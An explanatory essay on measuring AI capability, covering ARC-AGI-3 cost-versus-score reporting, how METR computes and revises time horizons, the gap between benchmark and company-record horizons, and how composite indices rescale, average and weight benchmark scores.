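ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and connects the results of the same model at different reasoning levels. On such a plot, a reader can see when one result is both better and cheaper than another. The figures that ARC Prize published for GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games it uses to test commercial models, with costs rounded here to the nearest $100, show why this is worth doing:

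| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, adapted setup | Cost, standard setup | Cost, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

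The maximum reasoning setting was unexpectedly the cheapest in both setups, probably because a model that thinks less per turn takes more turns to finish a game or reach the cut-off. The lowest setting cost more and gave worse results. The adapted setup performed better and cost less than the other at every level of effort, so the disputed choice of setup affects the cost of success as well as the score.

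A score is incomplete without its budget because spending more can often raise it, through extra attempts, longer reasoning or more computing power. A low score can also be impressive for its price. The best entry in the 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the puzzles, scored only 24%, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) puts its cost at $0.20 per task. In 2026 the winning entry scored 91.25%, and the winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest reached 72.56%, with software that runs offline. Those entries were built for the benchmark, so they are better evidence of the cost of solving such puzzles than of general ability.

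Developers now advertise costs alongside scores. IBTimes UK reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. Small flaws in the comparison hardly matter to a cost difference that large, but the score difference is less certain because Astra's result covered all 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. The leaderboard excluded the other nine, or 7% of the test, because another model had taken over on them.

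How a model's cost compares with a person's depends on which human costs are counted. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. At the 42% completion rate on the public games, this is about $35 per completed game. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $342 per game, roughly ten times as much, though its games were harder than the public ones. ARC Prize suggests that the energy used by the brain is a closer equivalent to a model's running costs, and prices it at less than a tenth of a cent per game. On that basis, the model costs hundreds of thousands of times as much per game as a person, even though it needs half as many actions.

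Dollar figures also go out of date. OpenAI cut the price of its Astra model's tokens by 20% between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, so an identical run would have become cheaper without any technical change. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tests coding agents on ARC-AGI-3's public games and reports token use instead of dollars, because the agents ran on subscription accounts that did not bill each run. Token counts are a steadier measure for one model, but they can't be compared directly between models with different prices. A reader who has the number of tokens, the price per token and the date of the test can recalculate the cost when prices change.

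## Measuring ability by the length of task a system can finish

Customers need to know how much work a system can take over, as well as what a run costs. METR, a research non-profit, measures this with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, however long the system takes.

METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is probably the most widely cited picture of AI progress. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), 4 minutes for GPT-4, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released by Anthropic in February 2026). Hours of work are easier to picture than a benchmark percentage, but they come from a statistical fit that involves several choices.

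### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the procedure for METR's 228 software tasks, which range from looking up a fact to training a classifier. About four software engineers attempt each task, and a program checks whether they succeeded. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours and a fourth fails, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours, and the failed attempt has no effect. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate.

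METR then runs the AI system on the same tasks, typically eight times each, and scores every run as pass or fail. The third step is to fit a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the length of the task, t:

logit p = α − β·log₂(t)

Here logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The fitted α and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the size of its family. A family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

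If t is in hours, α is the logit for a one-hour task, because log₂(1) is 0. β determines how quickly success declines, since each doubling of the length multiplies the odds by e^(−β). Take a system with α = 2.4 and β = 0.6:

| Task length | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 16 hours | 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99.7% | 97% | 92% | 77% | 50% | 23% |

The last step is to choose a level q and find the length at which p equals q:

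t_q = 2^((α − logit q)/β)

At 50% the odds are even and the logit is 0, so the horizon is 2^(2.4/0.6) = 2⁴ = 16 hours. This system fails nearly a quarter of four-hour tasks, and it succeeds at some that take a person more than a week. People often misread such a horizon as meaning that the system can do any task of up to 16 hours.

### What the choice of level does

The same curve gives much shorter horizons at stricter success levels. The horizon is about 3.2 hours at 80% (logit 1.39) and about 5 minutes at 99% (logit 4.60). If the pass mark is an eight-hour working day, this system passes at the 50% level and fails at the 80% level on the same test results.

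How far the horizon falls depends on β and on the shape of the curve. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler shape, in which a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success then decays like a radioactive substance. If H is the 50% horizon,

p = 0.5^(t/H).

For every system, the 80% horizon is therefore H × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32 H, about a third of the 50% horizon. The table compares Ord's model with three logistic curves that share a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

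| Level | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.7 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 2.3 hours | 3.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 76 minutes | 1.8 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 14 minutes |

Published ratios are lower than a third. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) collects METR figures that put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes at the 50% level and 25 minutes at the 80% level, a ratio of 18%. For OpenAI's earlier o3, the figures were 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes, a ratio of 22%. Both ratios are close to the 20% that a logistic curve with β = 0.6 gives.

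This is weaker evidence against Ord than it looks, because the logistic fit lowers the ratio. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A steep curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, such as 99.7% at one minute. A few careless failures on those tasks are very unlikely under such a curve, so the fitted curve is shallower, which shortens the 80% horizon and lengthens the 50% horizon. Because the 50% horizon can fall when a system does strictly better, it is an awkward basis for comparing two systems that are close together.

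Ord's model can be right for each kind of task and yet overestimate the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon for a mixture. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate on each of two kinds of task, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours on half of the tasks and 32 hours on the rest. Across all the tasks, the 50% horizon is about 9.6 hours and the 80% horizon about 2.5 hours, a ratio of 26%. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, so the failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer. The March note also tried a Weibull curve, which generalises Ord's to allow for a falling failure rate, and it predicted unseen results about as well as METR's usual curve. The data do not show which curve is right, and the choice affects the 80% and 99% horizons.

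### The case for 50% and the case for stricter levels

The main argument for 50% is that evaluators can estimate the task length most reliably at that level. METR fitted Claude Opus 4.6's results with about a dozen reasonable curves, and the estimates varied by a factor of about 1.5 at the 50% level and 2 at the 80% level. Estimates at 99% are much harder to make. A system with a true success rate of 99% has a 45% chance of completing 80 runs without a failure, so a suite needs hundreds of runs on short tasks to tell 99% from 97%. The tasks must also be almost faultless, because if one in ten has a broken scoring program, no system can reach 99%.

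The argument for stricter success levels is that few people would hand over work to a system that succeeds only half the time. If failures go undetected, as in the earlier comparison of a cheap and an expensive system, a customer may lose more from them than the successes save. Long projects make this worse because every part has to succeed, as with all-pass scoring.

Some users should want a horizon set at a lower success rate. An attacker who can try many times cares about tasks on which the system succeeds occasionally. On the example curve, the 10% horizon is about 200 hours, but none of METR's 228 tasks is longer than 30 hours, so that figure would be an extrapolation.

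Fixed and coin-flip systems, described in the previous section, can also have the same 50% horizon, so the horizon alone doesn't distinguish them. Nguyen and Fithian account for this difference in one of their statistical models by including a term for how much repeated runs of one system on one task tend to agree. An evaluator who publishes a horizon could easily publish that agreement too.

### From 170 tasks to a week of work

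METR's original chart, from March 2025, used 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR replaced that suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228. It added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because they were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of those 31.

The models' horizons changed, although the models had not. GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR had also moved to different testing software, which had a smaller effect overall, though GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Because older models tended to fall and newer ones to rise, recent progress looked faster:

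| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR had to reuse the old results for models from before 2023 in the first row, so the suites agree there partly because they share data. The column on the right matters more to anyone quoting the chart, because the same chart lets a person say that horizons grow 17-fold or 3.6-fold a year, depending on how fast they want progress to look.

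The new suite soon ran short of hard tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes it as nearly saturated. An evaluator needs plenty of tasks that a system fails in order to locate the point where the system fails half the time. METR gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR kept adding models to the chart until May, when it added Claude Mythos, though METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that it sometimes skips releases.

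METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It concentrates on abilities that could speed up AI research, and its new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year.

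Some news reports compared this with a doubling time of four months on the original chart. METR's original figure was about seven months, and four months is close to the trend since 2023 on the January suite. Growth looks nearly steady when compared with the four-month figure, but twice as fast as before when compared with the seven-month one. METR's headline figures are usually 50% horizons. If the working week is also a 50% horizon, of 40 hours, a curve with β = 0.6 would put the 80% horizon at about 8 hours.

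Kinniment and colleagues also included work that no program can score. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged whether they could use the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

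Counting useful designs is pass-or-fail scoring, and it would show no progress on the first of these tasks because every model scores zero. METR's graded scale gives partial credit, so it does show some progress. Faisal reports that all models were "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, and that Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

The update includes two caveats about these results. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, and few of its tasks need judgement, so it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at such tasks. METR also calculates a second index, MCI, using a separate statistical method, which is a sensible precaution because the first index depends on task lengths that are mostly estimates.

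### Changing the tasks and their lengths

The March note ranks the choice of tasks first among the sources of uncertainty in the January suite. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the public tasks, which made up about 15% of the suite. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of long machine-learning tasks, on which the model had done much better than its predecessor. Those successes were probably genuine, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks and the model is good at this kind of optimisation in general, but a few tasks still accounted for 40% of the 12-hour estimate.

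The human times also contain errors. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. But METR could check the expert estimates only on tasks that somebody had finished, and experts may well be less accurate on the longer tasks that nobody finished.

Random errors of this kind bias the estimated horizons. Tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely than others to have had their times overestimated, so a system that solves them gets too much credit. By adding more noise and extrapolating backwards, METR found that removing the errors might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The errors also blur the boundary between tasks that a system can and can't do, which makes the fitted curve too shallow and the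 80% horizons probably too short.

METR also found a mistake in its fit, which until March 2026 included a penalty on steep slopes. Removing the penalty reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A curve with the same slope for every system best predicted unseen results, which suggests that the separate slopes METR normally estimates are mostly noise. But a shared slope makes the ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons the same for every system, so both horizons must have the same doubling time. Such a fit therefore can't show whether the 80% horizon is growing more slowly than the 50% horizon.

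*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, tested how errors in the human completion times affect the trend. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's usual method excludes these attempts, much as ARC-AGI-3's human baseline excludes players who get stuck, so it underestimates how long tasks take. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

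If every task really takes twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon doubles. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line moves up but keeps its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the ratio of true to recorded length grows or shrinks with the length of the task. For example, if a task with recorded length t really takes c·t^γ, each horizon H becomes c·H^γ, and a doubling time of d becomes d/γ.

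ErnestScribbler points out that γ would be above 1 if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers. The recorded times for those tasks would then be shorter than an average engineer would need, and progress would be faster than the chart shows. With γ = 1.2, a doubling time of 131 days would become 109. This can't be tested with the public data, but METR presumably knows who attempted which task and could settle the matter.

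The doubling time is robust to errors in the human times, but it depends on the task suite and the start year. Replacing the suite in January changed the trend since 2023 by 21%, and changing the start year more than halves the doubling time.

### An hour is not always worth the same

METR's formula treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty, which would be a problem even if the times were measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by reanalysing 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), that can only rise. All the systems share this curve, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

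The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take a few minutes. Increasing a system's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that difficulty rises by 1 unit for each doubling of task length outside the flat stretch and by 0.2 units inside it. The flat stretch, from 2 to 30 minutes, covers 3.9 doublings but adds only 0.8 units of difficulty, so a system can cross it with an improvement that would gain it less than one doubling elsewhere.

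Some of the growth in METR's fastest trend spans this flat stretch. On the January suite, GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. Part of the growth since 2024 may therefore reflect the flat stretch rather than unusually fast improvement. The flat stretch can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve, because the curve is steep again over that range.

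Nguyen and Fithian tested their models on results not used to fit them, using several proper scoring rules. Their curves predicted success better than METR's did, even when they used METR's shared slope, and the horizons differed most in the flat region. One of the models also uses item response theory, which estimates task difficulty and system ability together, so tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth on the chart, but they object to reading equal steps on it as equal gains in ability. This objection will matter again if METR's new, longer tasks also have a flat or steep stretch.

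### Benchmarks against company records

Software tasks with automatic scoring are a narrow sample of work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites differences from real work that METR itself listed: its tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource, and rarely penalize a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, since a system that can't do a simplified version of a job is unlikely to manage the full job. But the differences suggest that horizons are shorter on real work than on the benchmark.

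In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam tries to measure how much shorter the horizon is on real work than on benchmarks. Naam uses records, published by OpenAI and Google in 2026, of how often AI agents succeed at tasks given to them by the companies' own staff. At the 80% level, Naam finds a horizon of 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening.

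The company's figures support Naam on several points. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for tasks in two bands of human working time. Taking each band at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's kind of curve through the two points gives rough horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
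| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| β | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At the 50% level, the horizon doubled every five months, close to METR's trend. At the 80% level, it grew so slowly that doubling would take about a year and a half. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks, but by these figures their reliability on short ones did not improve as much. The 80% horizons should be treated with caution because they extrapolate from tasks on which the agents failed more often than not. If the pattern is real, a fit with one slope for all systems would have hidden it.

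The gap of 33 to 41 times is less secure because Naam extrapolates the benchmark side of the comparison. Naam predicts current models' horizons from a general capability index, using a rule of thumb that held for earlier models. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

Part of the remaining gap may come from basing task lengths on different people's times. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the problem, and Naam accepts that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own experienced researchers, a "16-minute" task there could take more than two hours by METR's standard. The full factor of ten would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Nobody has timed both groups on the same set of tasks, which would be the obvious way to find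 out.

The company records also mix very different kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If staff give better agents more of the difficult work, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability. These rates also count a task as a success only if the agent finished it alone, so an agent that does most of a job before a researcher corrects it may save hours and still be recorded as failing.

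Other evidence supports the existence of a gap but does not show how large it is. The research organisation Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, although two of them led its own capability index. That standard is a demanding pass mark at a single organisation, so it cannot be converted into a horizon. Records from other developers would help, but Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and it redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

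### Claims that survive a change of model

The safest claim is that horizons on well-defined software tasks have grown greatly, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a factor of 180. Even if the human completion times made the later horizon 2.3 times too long, and leaving out the public tasks cut it by a further 40%, the factor would still be about 47.

Horizon estimates rarely support firm claims about neighbouring models. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and Lee notes that this helped give an impression of accelerating progress. But the interval for Opus 4.6 extended down to 5 hours, below GPT-5.2's estimate of about 6, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 from METR's private tasks alone was about 7 hours. An evaluator choosing between two such models would learn more from comparing their results on each task than from comparing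 their horizons.

Statements such as "AI can do a week of work" are sound only if they specify the success rate, the kind of task, and whose week is meant. If the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the task length falls from a week to about a day. On the tasks that OpenAI's staff assign, it is a couple of hours at 50% and perhaps a quarter of an hour at 80%.

Horizons double within months in every reanalysis of METR's data, and also in OpenAI's records at the 50% level. The exact rate is much less certain, and forecasts are sensitive to it. Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of 16 hours today, and a forecaster wants to predict when its successors will reach 160 hours, about a month of work. That tenfold increase requires 3.3 doublings, which would take about 10 months at the January suite's rate since 2024, or about 21 months at its rate since 2019. An error of a factor of 2.3 in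 today's horizon would move the date by less, between three and a half and eight months depending on the rate, so justifying the trend's start year would improve the forecast more than refining the estimate of today's horizon.

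## Combining many tasks into one number

METR can compare looking up a fact with training a classifier because it measures both by how long they take a human. Most tests have no such common unit. One benchmark may produce pass rates, game points and running times. Combining them into an index requires putting the scores on one scale, choosing a type of average and deciding how much each task counts.

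### Rescaling scores: the case of Atari

A weighted average assumes that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another, as Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018) note in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*. Raw scores in video games don't meet this condition. A good player may earn 20 points in one Atari game and 20,000 in another, so the second game would decide almost any average of raw points. Researchers who tested systems on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, dealt with this by comparing each score with those of a human tester and of a program that presses buttons at random:

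human-normalised score = (system − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 and the human tester scores 100%, but there is no upper limit. If random play earns 2 points, the tester 30 and the system 400, the system scores 398/28, or 1,421%. Researchers then summarised dozens of such percentages by their mean or median, which can give very different pictures. Here are three made-up systems on five games:

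| System | Scores on the five games | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, 60%, 80%, 90%, 2,000% | 454% | 80% |
| B | 110%, 120%, 130%, 140%, 150% | 130% | 130% |
| C | 0%, 0%, 130%, 140%, 150% | 84% | 130% |

System A has by far the highest mean score, although a person beats it at four games out of five. Systems B and C have the same median score, although C plays two of the games no better than chance.

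Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues criticised both the mean and the median in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). A few outlying games can dominate the mean, and the median stays the same even if a system scores zero on nearly half of the games. The paper recommended the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. This limits the influence of one very high score and uses more of the data than the median does. But it ignores the worst quarter of the scores, so it would be a poor choice for someone who needs a system that never fails badly.

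Rescaling also changes how much each game counts. If the human tester in the example had scored 58 instead of 30, the system's 1,421% would have fallen to 711%. Games that the tester happened to play badly therefore have more influence on an average of these percentages, though nobody chose to give them more weight.

### What each mean assumes

Suppose two coding agents each try to speed up three programs. The *specialist* leaves two unchanged and makes the third 16 times as fast. The *all-rounder* makes all three twice as fast.

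| Agent | Speed-ups | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 1, 16 | 6 | 2.5 | 1.45 |
| All-rounder | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by three, the geometric mean is the cube root of the product, and the harmonic mean is three divided by the sum of the reciprocals. The specialist wins on the arithmetic and geometric means but loses on the harmonic mean.

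The harmonic mean fits a customer who runs each program once, if all three used to take equally long. Say each took 16 seconds, or 48 in total. The specialist cuts the total to 16 + 16 + 1 = 33 seconds, which is 1.45 times as fast, and the all-rounder cuts it to 24, which is twice as fast. Speeding up the third program can't save more than the 16 seconds it used to take.

The arithmetic mean suits a customer who runs each program for a fixed time and wants as much output as possible. If each program runs for an hour, the specialist's versions do work that used to take 1 + 1 + 16 = 18 hours, and the all-rounder's do work that used to take 6. The specialist is then three times as good, provided that an hour's output from the original third program is worth as much as an hour's output from either of the others.

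The geometric mean gives every doubling the same credit, wherever it occurs. The specialist achieved four doublings and the all-rounder three. This mean is useful when the starting point is arbitrary, though it measures neither time saved nor work done. If the test's designer had started from a version of the third program that was already ten times as fast, the same finished programs would have speed-ups of 1, 1 and 1.6 for the specialist and 2, 2 and 0.2 for the all-rounder. The all-rounder would then lead on the arithmetic mean, by 1.4 to 1.2, and the specialist on the harmonic mean, by 1.14 to 0.5, reversing both original rankings. On the geometric mean, the specialist would still be 26% ahead. However, a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so an evaluator has to decide what score to give a failed task.

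### Eight coding agents under two rules

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of choice in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* Two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, compare agents' attempts to speed up real software with an expert's version. GSO's score is the share of its 102 tasks on which the agent's program is correct and at least as fast as the expert's. SWE-fficiency divides the agent's speed-up by the expert's on each of its 498 tasks, raises any ratio below 0.001 to 0.001, and takes the harmonic mean of the ratios.

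Eight agents appear on both public leaderboards, which makes 28 pairs of agents. Chen and colleagues kept the agents' outputs fixed and changed only the scoring rule. The last row below comes from a further test, in which they raised SWE-fficiency's minimum ratio from 0.001 to 0.5. The correlation in that row is calculated from the published ranks.

| Ranking | Compared with | Rank correlation | Pairs in opposite order |
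|---|---|---|---|
| GSO, official | SWE-fficiency, official | 0.452 | 9 |
| SWE-fficiency outputs under GSO's rule | GSO, official | 0.762 | 6 |
| GSO outputs under SWE-fficiency's rule | SWE-fficiency, official | 0.238 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency outputs, minimum of 0.5 | SWE-fficiency, official | 0.595 | 8 |

Each of the middle two rows compares outputs from two different benchmarks under one rule, so neither measures how much changing the rule reorders a single set of outputs. The benchmarks agree better when both use GSO's rule and worse when both use the harmonic mean. With only eight agents, a correlation below about 0.74 is hard to distinguish from no relationship, so the gap between 0.452 and 0.238 means little.

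The last row compares the same outputs under two rules that differ in one constant. Changing that constant reversed the order of eight pairs of models, nearly as many as switching to a benchmark with different tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from first to third, GPT-5 fell from second to fifth, and Claude Opus 4.6 rose from third to first.

The constant matters so much because the harmonic mean adds up reciprocals. A task on which the agent matches the expert adds 1 to the sum, while a task at the minimum of 0.001 adds 1,000. An agent that matched the expert on 497 tasks and scored the minimum on one more would get 498/1,497, or 0.33, instead of 1. In the actual results, the worst ten tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of each agent's sum. For Claude Opus 4.5, a single task made up a third of the sum, and matching the expert on that task would have raised its score from 0.225 to about 0.34.

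Chen and colleagues accept that a benchmark may reasonably penalize severe failures. The harmonic mean would reflect total running time if the experts' versions all took equally long. If each took one second, a customer who ran all 498 of Claude Opus 4.5's programs would spend a third of the time waiting for that one. But the real programs take different amounts of time, and a failed attempt counts as no speed-up, so the penalty depends on how much the expert sped up the program. Failing where the expert doubled the speed gives a ratio of 0.5, while failing where the expert achieved a 500-fold speed-up gives 0.002. The tasks with the largest expert speed-ups therefore had the most weight in the benchmark.

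### Weights from simplicity

A designer can also set the weights openly. The most ambitious proposal derives them from theory. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any machine. IQ would not do, because it places a person relative to a group, and the range of machines keeps changing. They recognised that weighting different areas of performance is a fundamental problem even for human tests. Their answer was to include every task that a computer could generate and to give simpler tasks more weight:

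Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, and the sum runs over every computable environment μ, meaning any task in which the system acts and receives rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million.

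Nobody can compute this number. The sum has infinitely many terms, and K, like the program lengths in Chollet's definition of intelligence, has no general method of calculation. Proving that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever finish. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so the weights do too.

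In *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, Pereyda and Holder (2025) describe attempts to approximate the measure. One used a hundred thousand randomly generated environments. Each meant almost nothing on its own, so a low score did not show what a system was bad at. Random sampling also rarely produces a complex environment. Pereyda and Holder instead map existing tests by their complexity and by how much they differ from one another, so that a near-copy of a test already included adds little. They have tried this only on simple domains, but it addresses a flaw in plain averages, where five similar tests give one skill five times the weight.

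Even a computable version would be of little use to a customer. Describing the task of filling in a tax return takes a much longer program than describing noughts and crosses, so the tax return would count for almost nothing under these weights.

### Weights from experts

Composite scores for automated vehicles commonly use expert judgement. Engineers choose indices for safety, driving performance, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. In one method, experts rank the indices by importance and estimate how many times as important each is as the one ranked below it.

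Suppose the experts rate driving performance as 1.2 times as important as comfort, and safety as 1.4 times as important as driving performance. Comfort, driving performance and safety then have weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.68, or 26%, 31% and 43% of the total. A cautious car that scores 95 for safety, 60 for driving performance and 70 for comfort gets 78 overall. A smoother car that scores 80, 90 and 90 gets 86. The cautious car would score higher overall only if the experts rated safety as more than 3.1 times as important as driving performance.

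The experts at least state their values openly, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the score with different weights. But whatever the weights, a high score for comfort can still offset a low score for safety. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs to set a minimum safety score as well as a weight.

### Weights from a curator

For language models, the curator of an index usually sets the weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to four categories and divides each among two or three tests:

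| Category | Test | Weight | What enters the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Rating from comparisons of work on business projects |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Share of objectives met, or 0 if the agent breaks a safeguard |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | All-pass rate on questions about long documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Graded code changes, with 0 for failing any blocking check |
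| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Average success |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Average success |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Average success |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Accuracy (10%) and 1 − hallucination rate (5%) |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Accuracy |

The index averages different kinds of quantities, and some of the conversions act as extra weights. AA-Briefcase produces an open-ended rating, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 rating points is therefore worth 5% of the test's maximum score, or 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled this without changing the published weight of 15%. Oddly, a model that declined every question on AA-Omniscience would get the full 5 points for the hallucination component.

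Curators also replace tests as models master them. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped the science test GPQA Diamond because leading models had saturated it, and doubled the weight of private tests to 40%. Version 5 followed in late October. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that the weight of private tests rose to 60% and that the best model's lead over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12.

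IT之家 attributes the wider gap to private questions, which remove the gains developers had made by optimising for public ones. That is plausible, but version 5 also put much more weight on long agentic tasks, which the open models may be worse at. The gap is 12 points only if Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46 against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5, counts as an open model, and its developer had not yet released it. The best model already available for download scored 32, which makes the gap 26 points.

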